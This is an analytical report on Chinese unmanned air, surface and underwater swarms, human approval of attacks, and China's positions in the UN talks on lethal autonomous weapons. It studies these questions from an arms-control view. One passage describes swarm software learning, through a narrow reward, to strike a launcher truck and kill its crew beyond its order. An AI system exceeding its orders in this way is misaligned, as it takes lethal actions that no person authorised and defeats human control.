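Most of the problems get harder as swarms grow. Chi and colleagues warn that training time increases exponentially with the number of drones. If each drone has 12 commands, five drones have about 250,000 possible combinations of commands at each step, while the number for 48 drones is 52 digits long. Learning methods don't try every combination, but this growth is one reason not to assume that tactics from a five-on-five test will work for a truckload of drones. It is also part of the reason Chi and colleagues turned to the way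 animals hunt in groups.

In 2024, *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* still listed large mixed swarms, incomplete information and practical missions among the field's challenges. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main difficulty is getting these algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

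### Stopping drones and attacking vehicles

The argument from speed is strongest in defence, because the attacker decides when the fight starts and the defender has to keep up. Mistakes also tend to do less harm. If a swarm destroys the wrong small drone, for example, the owner loses a machine. These conditions often apply in the defensive tasks that Yuan Yun and co-authors would give to AI.

Even there, a person can decide before the attack. A ship's captain could authorise a swarm, for the next half hour, to intercept any unmanned aircraft that comes within three kilometres, flies below 500 metres and does not send a friendly signal. The captain can take ten minutes over that order, and the swarm can then react in milliseconds. Navies have long accepted a similar arrangement with close-in guns such as the Phalanx, which can fire automatically once the crew switches on that mode.

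The captain has then approved a class of target and an area, and the software picks the individual drones. On the open sea there may be little else in the area. Near a port, the area might also contain a journalist's camera drone or a rescue helicopter that the software mistakes for a drone. The captain could reduce this risk by adding an outer ring, between 12 and three kilometres out, where the swarm may follow an aircraft but not attack it. Drones flying at 180 km/h take three minutes to cross that ring, long enough for an officer to look at the group and call off the defence.

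Attacks on vehicles are different, because the attacker usually chooses the time. Loitering munitions can circle while an officer spends three minutes approving a list of 12 vehicles. Exceptions such as a missile launcher about to fire justify speed against those targets, but they don't justify letting a swarm attack every vehicle on a road without human approval.

A swarm sent to attack vehicles may meet defending drones on the way. The officer could let the swarm fight those drones automatically while still deciding which vehicles to attack. This limit would be fairly easy to enforce, because software can usually tell an object in the air from one on the ground much more reliably than it can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

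There would be a strong temptation to go beyond an order to stop drones, because the quickest way to stop a swarm may be to destroy its launcher. CETC's vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, so a minute after the first launch it still carries more than half of its 48 drones. One hit on the truck could stop all of those and would probably kill the crew. If engineers put the truck into the simulator and rewarded only the number of enemy drones destroyed, the software would soon learn to attack the truck, and an order to stop drones would then allow it to kill people without anyone having decided that it should.

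### Firing by accident

A person who needs 15 seconds to decide whether to fire can also decide not to. In January 2026, Taiwan's defence ministry reported that a PLA reconnaissance drone had briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, an island that Taiwan controls in the South China Sea. According to Morris and colleagues, the ministry said it had issued warnings over international radio channels, while the PLA described its flights in the area as routine and lawful training. If a swarm with standing permission to destroy any drone that came close had been guarding the island, it might have fired before anyone could issue a warning.

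Governments can overlook the loss of one drone. The danger is greater if both sides have automatic swarms in the air, because each may treat the other's response as a new attack. *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure*, a 2026 patent application, describes software that predicts what enemy aircraft will do and uses the prediction to choose its own moves. This is a sensible way to gain time in a battle, but in a crisis such software could mistake a patrol's turn for the start of an attack and respond to it.

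Rare mistakes also add up. Suppose 50 ships and bases each keep an automatic zone switched on through a 30-day crisis, and each zone has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of firing at something by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 78 percent.

Some Chinese authors worry about giving machines too much control. The 2019 article *Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away* warned of disaster if machines became totally autonomous. Engineers tend to express their doubts in technical terms. *Research progress in decision-making for unmanned intelligent swarm system and control* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2024) lists the safety of swarms and the difficulty of interpreting their decisions among the field's complex challenges. Interpretability also matters for escalation, because a government that cannot explain why its swarm fired will struggle to convince the other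 side that it was an accident.

The argument from speed can also be self-fulfilling. If each side takes its officers out of the decision because it expects the other to do the same, fights between swarms will become as short as both feared. Neither side has much reason to slow down alone, because a commander who keeps an officer in the decision when the enemy does not may lose drones or the ship they protect.

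Yuan Yun and co-authors leave it to people to start combat and to take direct command in politically sensitive cases. An automatic defence in the Taiwan Strait could break both rules by firing first, even if it followed its orders exactly. The PLA could avoid that by switching on the defence only after its leaders had decided to fight, or by having the swarm wait until the enemy attacked. But waiting would be risky, because the first sign of an attack by a one-way drone may be the explosion.

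## Swarms of unmanned boats and submarines

An officer usually has more time to decide at sea than in the air. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 12 kilometres in four minutes, while a boat at 35 knots takes 11 minutes and a submarine moving quietly at five knots takes well over an hour. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to leave people out of the decision at sea. The difficulty of communicating with the operator is a better reason, at least for underwater craft, because seawater blocks most radio signals.

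### Sending a picture through seawater

Surface boats can communicate by radio and satellite. Qiu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Key Technologies of Maritime Unmanned Systems*, warn that a boat's antenna limits its range in rough seas and that large, widely spread groups of boats are hard to connect. Submerged craft mostly communicate by sound. The table gives each link's typical data rate and the time it needs to send a 20-kilobyte picture.

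| Link | Data rate | Time for one picture | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, under water | 1 to 100 kilobits a second | 1.6 seconds to 2 minutes 40 seconds | Slow and unreliable |
| Laser, under water | 10 to 20 megabits a second | About 0.01 seconds | Reaches about 100 metres and needs exact aim |
| VHF radio, on the surface | Under 1 megabit a second | At least 0.16 seconds | Short range, sensitive to weather and interference |
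| Satellite, on the surface | Under 500 kilobits a second | At least 0.32 seconds | Delays and gaps in coverage |

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a signal takes almost seven seconds to cover ten kilometres. At the lowest rate in the table, an underwater vehicle at that distance could send a picture and receive an answer in about three minutes. A submarine moving at five knots would travel less than 500 metres in that time, so an officer could approve a torpedo attack on the submarine if the link held.

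Range and secrecy are harder problems. Qiu and colleagues write that underwater communication is so short-range and inefficient that people struggle to track the vehicles in real time. A vehicle that transmits sound may also reveal itself to the submarine it is following. It could rise and put up an antenna, or a boat above it could relay its signals by radio, but an enemy might spot the antenna or the boat.

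Faster software does not shorten the time sound takes to travel underwater. *Research on autonomous decision method of multi unmanned system* describes a simulated submarine search in which software commanded at least 50 unmanned craft of three types and produced each instruction within 250 milliseconds. If a ship sent such an instruction by sound to a vehicle ten kilometres away, the instruction would take more than 25 times as long to arrive as it took to calculate. Running the software on board the vehicle would avoid the wait but give the officer less chance to check the instruction.

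### The command ship

*Cooperative Application and Command and Control Assumption of Unmanned Combat System* (Yue, Wang and Zhao, 2022) sets out the most centralised Chinese scheme for unmanned craft at sea. Yue Lijun and Zhao Chaoxian work for a PLA unit, and Wang Fan works for the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute. According to Ditter, the institute makes drones for the PLA and sponsors the journal that published the article. Because the scheme is a proposal from a customer and a supplier, it is weak evidence of how the navy commands unmanned craft today.

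In the scheme, a command ship directs helicopters, surface ships, aerial drones, unmanned boats and underwater vehicles as they search together. They send back images, electromagnetic data and other intelligence, which the ship combines into one account of what is in the air, on the surface and underwater. If a drone, a boat and an underwater vehicle all detect the same frigate, combining their reports could prevent it from being counted as three targets.

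This gives an officer on the ship a better view than any single craft has. But Ditter's summary does not mention a person approving attacks, and software could do the combining. Yue and co-authors consider drone swarms best suited to four missions: long-term surveillance of sea areas, close reconnaissance of enemy shores, jamming and deception, and guiding long-range weapons. None of these requires the swarm itself to strike. If it guides a ship's missile, someone on the ship could still refuse to fire. Elsewhere in the article, however, Yue and co-authors include strikes among the tasks of unmanned systems.

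The scheme would work worst under water. If ten vehicles shared one acoustic channel of 10 kilobits a second and each sent a 20-kilobyte sonar picture, the last picture would arrive after 2 minutes 40 seconds. The officer's view below the surface might be several minutes old, compared with a second for the view of the air.

Other navy researchers want less central control. In *Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend decentralised swarms at sea and list being "completely autonomous" among the features of unmanned swarms. One co-author, Meng Xiangyao, also worked on the 2023 article with Qiu. That team wrote that unmanned systems at sea still struggle to carry out missions entirely alone, that people have to command them and intervene, and that teams of people and machines will remain the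 main arrangement for some time.

The two articles may differ because the 2024 one describes an ideal swarm and the 2023 one describes the available equipment. Qiu and colleagues' advice for the future supports this reading. They propose moving from small groups to large ones, from one domain to several, and from "fewer people" to none. They treat human intervention as a requirement of current technology, which is a weaker commitment than requiring a person to approve every attack.

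China also has a ship that could carry such a mixed force, the Zhu Hai Yun, whose launch state media showed in May 2022. *China's drone carrier hints at 'swarm' ambitions for Pacific* (Lauras, 2022) describes an 89-metre vessel, officially for research, that can operate autonomously and carry aerial, surface and underwater drones. Such a command ship might have no officer on board, in which case the person in Yue's scheme would need a link to the ship as well as to the drones.

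### From 56 boats in formation to six on patrol

The best-known Chinese boat swarms come from Yunzhou Tech, a company in Zhuhai that began by making small boats to test water quality. In 2018 it sailed 56 unmanned boats together, which The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Develops Swarming Drones to "Besiege and Expel" Vessels* (2021) calls a world record. According to Defense Mirror's *Chinese Firm Develops Intelligent High Speed Ship Drones*, the demonstration tested route planning, formation control and how to resolve conflicts between the boats' movements. Neither account suggests that the boats had a target.

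By November 2021 Yunzhou was working on boats that would surround an unwelcome vessel and drive it away. A company video showed six fast boats detecting, tracking and intercepting unknown vessels and collecting evidence, but it did not show who decided that a vessel was an intruder. Defense Mirror, which retells a Global Times report, writes that the boats can make decisions "completely on their own" throughout. The Maritime Executive describes the confrontation mode as still under development.

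The US Navy had tried something similar in 2014. Qiu and colleagues write that by the end of two American boat-swarm demonstrations, in 2014 and 2016, nobody had to take part in the control loop. The Maritime Executive, however, describes the 2014 programme as a test of whether one operator could control five boats. The operator may only have started the mission, but Qiu's article does not mention one.

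On 25 March 2026, the day state television showed the Atlas drones, China also released footage of a boat swarm off Zhuhai. Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm* (2026) identifies the boats as the L30, which is 7.5 metres long, reaches 35 knots and has a range of more than 300 nautical miles. They sailed to a patrol zone, searched it with radar and cameras, and closed in on a simulated intruder from several directions. The headline calls the swarm the first, which seems inconsistent with Yunzhou's earlier boats. Army Recognition does not name the L30's maker or report how many boats took part.

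Its description of the human role leaves unclear whether an operator must separately approve ramming a vessel. Operators authorise the mission but do not have to control each manoeuvre. Software identifies vessels, classifies their behaviour and determines whether to intervene, so it effectively selects targets within the patrol zone. The boats may also ram a vessel to stop it, and if ramming counts as a manoeuvre, nobody has to approve it separately. With radio contact and several minutes before an interception, separate approval would be easy to obtain.

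Academic work on interception tends to start after that decision. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interception Mission Planning of USV Swarms for Normally Distributed Targets*, plan for a moving target whose position and time of appearance are uncertain. They place more boats where the target is most likely to appear. For example, if its position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five kilometres, it has a 68 percent chance of appearing within five kilometres of the centre, so about seven of ten boats would wait there. The boats then track the target and withdraw together.

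A 2018 sea trial led by the Shenyang Institute of Automation had a similarly limited aim. Qiu and colleagues call it China's first trial of unmanned craft working together across domains. Although communications were poor, the craft autonomously tracked a small, fast target at sea and gathered evidence on it. The trial shows more convincingly than a simulation that such craft can follow a vessel without close supervision, but it did not test an attack.

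The state shipbuilding group's unmanned JARI boat conducts surveillance and carries weapons, but Qiu and colleagues do not say who authorises it to fire.

The war in Ukraine has given Chinese researchers a reason to want faster decisions. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* reports that many experts credit unmanned boats with helping Ukraine regain control of the western Black Sea. In response to attacks by such boats, Sun's *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2024) proposes a screen of cheap boats and aerial drones that would quickly confirm a suspicious intruder and strike as soon as they found it. The abstract describes craft with some ability to make their own decisions but does not specify who confirms the intruder. Confirmation matters more than the strike because a small boat speeding toward a harbour could be carrying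 explosives or a sick crew member.

### The Harbin torpedo trial

The clearest Chinese report of a machine engaging a target with no person involved describes a trial of a single underwater vehicle. Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University published it in the university's journal in July 2021, 11 years after the trial. The fullest English account is the South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*.

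In 2010 the team tested the vehicle at sea, apparently off Fujian province, in or near the Taiwan Strait, a location the newspaper worked out from partial coordinates on a map. The vehicle patrolled about ten metres down along a route the researchers had programmed. They had placed a device elsewhere that imitated the noise of a submarine. The vehicle switched to combat mode when its sonar picked up the noise. Futurism's *China Developed Autonomous Killer Robot Submarines* adds that the vehicle circled to work out the target's exact position. It then fired an unarmed torpedo, which hit the dummy. According to Liang and colleagues, nobody in China had previously tried a mock submarine hunt with "the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

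On a crewed submarine, sonar operators judge whether a contact is friendly and the captain makes the final decision to attack. In the trial, software did both jobs. People still chose the route and presumably programmed the vehicle to respond to submarine noises, so they approved an area and a class of target, and the vehicle selected the individual target. The trial took place eight years before Li Jiafu described drones that act with the human outside the loop.

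The evidence has serious gaps. TWZ's *China Tested an AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone a Decade Ago* notes that nobody has released details of the vehicle. CSET traces the university's "Smart Water" series of underwater vehicles to 1991, which fits Liang's account of a programme that began in the early 1990s. That does not establish that a Smart Water vehicle fired the torpedo. The South China Morning Post reports one hit but not how many torpedoes the vehicle fired or how many runs the team made.

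The evidence is weakest on identification. The newspaper's summary says the vehicle identified the dummy's origin, but its description of the test mentions only that the vehicle detected a noise. The researchers had supplied a target for it to find. To show that it could tell an enemy submarine from a friendly one, they would have needed at least two dummies, and the vehicle would have had to leave the friendly one alone.

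The team could have kept people involved despite poor communication. At a depth of ten metres, the vehicle could probably have surfaced within a minute to request permission by radio. It might have lost the target or revealed its position, but the trial seems to have been designed to test whether the vehicle could operate alone.

The Harbin team's test also used a single craft, not a swarm. Liang wrote that the vehicles mostly worked individually and that upgrades could let them patrol in packs, but also that newer ones could coordinate and attack one target from several positions at once. No account describes a trial of such an attack. Chen and Stewart's finding that Chinese swarm studies do not describe autonomous strikes therefore still holds, although the Harbin team had already tested the most controversial part of such a strike. In April 2025, *Development Status and Key Techniques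 for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Yan and Guan, 2025) still described the theory of swarms that combine air, surface and underwater craft as incomplete.

### Merchant ships and fishing boats

Qiu and colleagues attribute the need for autonomy at sea to the harsh environment, poor communication links and the demands of naval competition. They do not make the obvious argument that autonomous weapons would meet few civilians there, and they do not discuss civilian ships as a risk. Liang does not make that argument either in the newspaper's account.

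Surface swarms could mistake civilian vessels for warships in the Taiwan Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping routes and also a fishing ground. Suppose a swarm searches an area with five enemy warships and 400 merchant and fishing vessels. If its software mistakes one civilian vessel in a hundred for a warship, it would wrongly identify four of them as targets, almost as many as the real ones.

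Large warships are easier to recognise than missile launchers on a road, and most large merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio. A swarm ordered to attack only destroyers and spare anything broadcasting a civilian identity might make few mistakes. But a warship can broadcast a false identity, and a fishing crew may have no transmitter or switch it off. Taiwan also has missile boats not much longer than a large trawler. A commander who added those to the target list would put fishing crews at much greater risk.

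Some missions target civilian vessels. Yunzhou designed its interception boats to protect what China regards as its maritime rights, which in practice could mean chasing away foreign fishing boats. A blockade mainly targets merchant ships. In their 2024 simulation of an island blockade, Chen Huijie and colleagues counted keeping out external aid as part of success, and much of that aid would presumably arrive on civilian ships. Even if software identified every such ship correctly, that would not settle whether to warn it, board it or sink it.

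The argument is much stronger under water, where almost every large vessel is a warship, but it is hard to tell whose. Chinese, Taiwanese, American and Japanese submarines could all be near the Strait in a crisis, and sinking the wrong one could kill dozens of people and bring another country into the war. Civilians are also at some risk, because a torpedo that follows sound may turn towards a merchant ship overhead unless its designers have set a minimum depth.

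Craft on the seabed would be harder to supervise. Liang described a version that could lie there until a war began, and Qiu and colleagues described systems that wait for long periods until someone wakes them remotely. The officer who sends the wake-up signal decides when the weapon becomes active, but cannot know which vessels will pass over it in the following weeks. If a ceasefire were then agreed, the officer would have to contact the weapon again to switch it off.

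## Swarm concepts and China's position at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats have proposed five tests for deciding which autonomous weapons to ban, including whether anybody can still stop the weapon. They made the proposal in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the treaty. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them.

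In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Elsa Kania, writing for Lawfare, a website on law and security, found no such support in the position paper that China released in April 2018. But a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation called for a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania writes in her CNAS commentary, *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), that the delegation stressed that the ban would cover use only, and that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

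The two announcements were compatible, since a ban on use would still allow anyone to develop such swarms. The blinding laser protocol likewise forbids states to use or transfer the lasers, but not to develop them.

In December 2021, China submitted a paper on military uses of AI to the CCW's review conference. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* objected that the paper did not mention restricting machines that choose targets and fire on their own. China was more specific eight months later.

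### The five features

In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the diplomats divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

- **Lethality:** it carries a large enough payload to kill, and has the means to do so.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
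- **Impossibility of termination:** once the operation has started, there is no way to end it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China listed nearly the same features in 2018, in a passage quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, but it used them then to define all lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2022 it has used them to define only the unacceptable ones, so a weapon that lacks some of these features can count as autonomous and still be acceptable.

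China's paper proposes a legal ban only on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The preceding paragraph introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which leaves room for more features. If each of the five is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the ban would cover one of them.

The fourth feature narrows the ban most, because few armies want a weapon that kills regardless of its target. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so a ban limited to such weapons would mostly repeat existing law.

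China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide for itself how to put this into practice.

### Three swarms

The five features give different results for different swarms. Suppose three swarms carry warheads:

- One attacks a preset list. An officer chooses a bridge, a radar station and a fuel depot before launch, the drones share them out, and the officer can recall the drones at any time.
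- Another searches for a class of target. It has orders to attack any air-defence launcher in a marked area for an hour. Jamming cuts the operator's link after ten minutes, and the drones carry on.
- The last keeps learning in the field, with a working link. Several launchers turn out to be under camouflage nets, so its software begins to treat a net as a sign of a launcher.

| | Preset list | Search after the link fails | Learning in the field |
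|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No | Arguable | No |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes, while the link is down | No |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond human expectation | No | No | Probably |
| **Banned if all five are required** | No | No | No |
| **Banned if any one is enough** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Banned if lethal and any one other** | No | Yes | Probably |

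The words "entire process" make the second feature hard to apply to the searching swarm. An officer could intervene for the first ten minutes, which may be enough to keep the swarm outside the definition. But if the task starts only when the drones find a launcher, nobody has control during any of it. China accepts that this feature and the fifth need more specific criteria.

The table also oversimplifies whether anyone can stop the searching swarm. Its orders expire after an hour, and a lawyer could argue that a time limit is a way to end the operation. Jamming might also cut off only some of the drones. China wrote of terminating "the device" in 2018 and "the operation" in 2022. An officer who can recall only 20 of 48 drones can stop those devices but not the operation.

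A swarm searching for launchers will sometimes mistake a civilian truck for one. But it is attacking only what it identifies as a launcher, so on a plain reading it does not kill regardless of target. China does not say how many such mistakes would make a weapon indiscriminate.

The learning swarm may start attacking farm trucks parked under nets, which its officers probably did not expect. Software that learned its tactics in a simulator and no longer changes would not have the fifth feature, even if those tactics were surprising.

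A cumulative reading bans none of the three swarms. Even a searching swarm that also learned in the field would be allowed, because it would still lack the fourth feature. An any-one reading bans all three, but only because lethality is on the list, and it would also ban rifles, which China cannot have meant. The reading in the last row is more sensible and separates the preset-list swarm from the other two, but China did not propose it.

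The searching swarm fits neither of the two categories in China's paper, so the paper has no rule for it. Nobody can suspend the swarm once the link fails, so it does not meet the conditions for an acceptable weapon, but it also lacks at least two features of an unacceptable one. CETC's Atlas drones would also fall outside both categories if the mission they can reportedly complete without a signal includes an attack.

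Other countries' proposals would not clearly ban the searching swarm either. *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, describes a 2022 proposal by seven European countries to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The searching swarm might well escape that ban because an officer sent it. But the European proposal would still require "appropriate human control" over the swarm, while under China's proposal it falls between the categories.

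### One weapon or forty-eight

Another problem for swarms is that China's wording seems to describe single machines. The 2022 paper focuses on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload" and gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy that raises no humanitarian concern.

In a swarm, the drone that finds a target may not be the one that attacks it. For example, a scout searches an area and labels a vehicle as a launcher, and another drone dives on the position it receives. Together they make an autonomous weapon, but neither is one when judged separately, because the autonomous scout is unarmed and the armed drone does not choose the target. However, China exempts autonomy only where it is outside the "killing chain", so a diplomat could reply that a scout whose label triggers an attack is part of that chain.

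The expert group's draft definition deals with this better. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A swarm of scouts and attackers is such a combination. The searching swarm would count as an autonomous weapon, and so would the learning swarm if nobody approves its targets. The swarm with the preset list probably would not, since an officer selected the targets.

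The draft definition does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate, unstoppable or able to learn. But it is not a ban, and the experts had agreed on it only provisionally. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition in the draft final report (ICRC, 2026).

### The talks of 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's later remarks in a UN meeting transcript. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed it. Because the decision was by consensus, China either supported the text or chose not to block it.

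By then the text was weaker. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) relays the Washington Post's account of the final day, in which American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed. One would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. That clause would have mattered more to swarms than any of the five features, because the searching swarm could have attacked after its link failed only if an officer had already reviewed the target. Tan does not report whether China defended the clause.

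In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But governments did not all interpret it the same way. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said for the record at the closing session that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

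In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN has 193 members, so the total does not show how China voted. China had abstained in December 2023, when the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Most countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists China among those that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, but does not specify which of the two China expressed.

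Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still asked countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, the part closest to China's own plan to prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. The countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

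China gives up little by supporting a protocol as long as another country can block it. A year earlier, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for these talks and urged everyone to keep to consensus. It repeated that military AI should comply with the laws of war and minimize unintended casualties. It did not mention the five features or call for a ban.

While the conference was meeting, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work, and describes the agreement more narrowly,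 as covering "major" decisions. Even Bessent's broader version might permit an officer to mark an area and launch a swarm to search it, since the officer has been involved in the decision.

### Why the definition is so narrow

Some Western analysts suspect that China wants to look responsible without giving up weapons it may need. In 2018, Kania described China's diplomacy as strategic ambiguity and said it seemed to prefer keeping its options open. Kania cited the change between the 2016 and 2018 papers and the air force's swarm contest, and also suggested that China might be using the talks to condemn American efforts without restraining its own. The study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the threshold in the five features extremely high.

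China's 2022 paper supports the charge that its definition is narrow. It is weaker evidence of a plan to protect swarms, because it does not mention them and the definition would also exclude almost every other autonomous weapon.

Chinese delegates interviewed for the same study did not regard the definition as narrow. They can point to the conditions for acceptable weapons, and to the 2022 paper's demand for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. The definition's fifth feature also seems to reflect a real fear of losing control, which would be natural for a party that insists on commanding its army. Many PLA authors want to keep a person involved in strikes, so the diplomats' concern exists within the military too.

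If loss of control were the main worry, a lethal weapon that nobody can stop would be bad enough to ban, even if it did not learn or kill indiscriminately. The diplomats' best answer is that such a weapon does not meet their criteria for acceptable weapons, but this leaves each government to decide what to do about it.

Diplomats and military researchers may also work separately. The delegation may not have known about the air force's contest in April 2018, and engineers who publish on target assignment have little reason to read UN papers. This is conjecture, and the 2022 paper counts against a complete separation, since whoever drafted it seems to have known how the military thinks about autonomy. The paper divides the killing chain into the same steps, from observation to action, that Dong Xiwang and colleagues use for swarms. It also proposes that the experts treat defensive weapons separately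 from offensive ones, much as Yuan Yun and co-authors single out defensive tasks for AI.

A government could support a ban that excluded swarms either to protect its own or because it sincerely believed the five features described the real danger, so China's willingness to accept a protocol does not show which motive it has. Its response to the clause on human review of targets would be better evidence, because accepting that clause would constrain the PLA. If another country proposes the clause again before 2028, China will have to decide whether to accept that an officer must see what a swarm has found before the swarm attacks.
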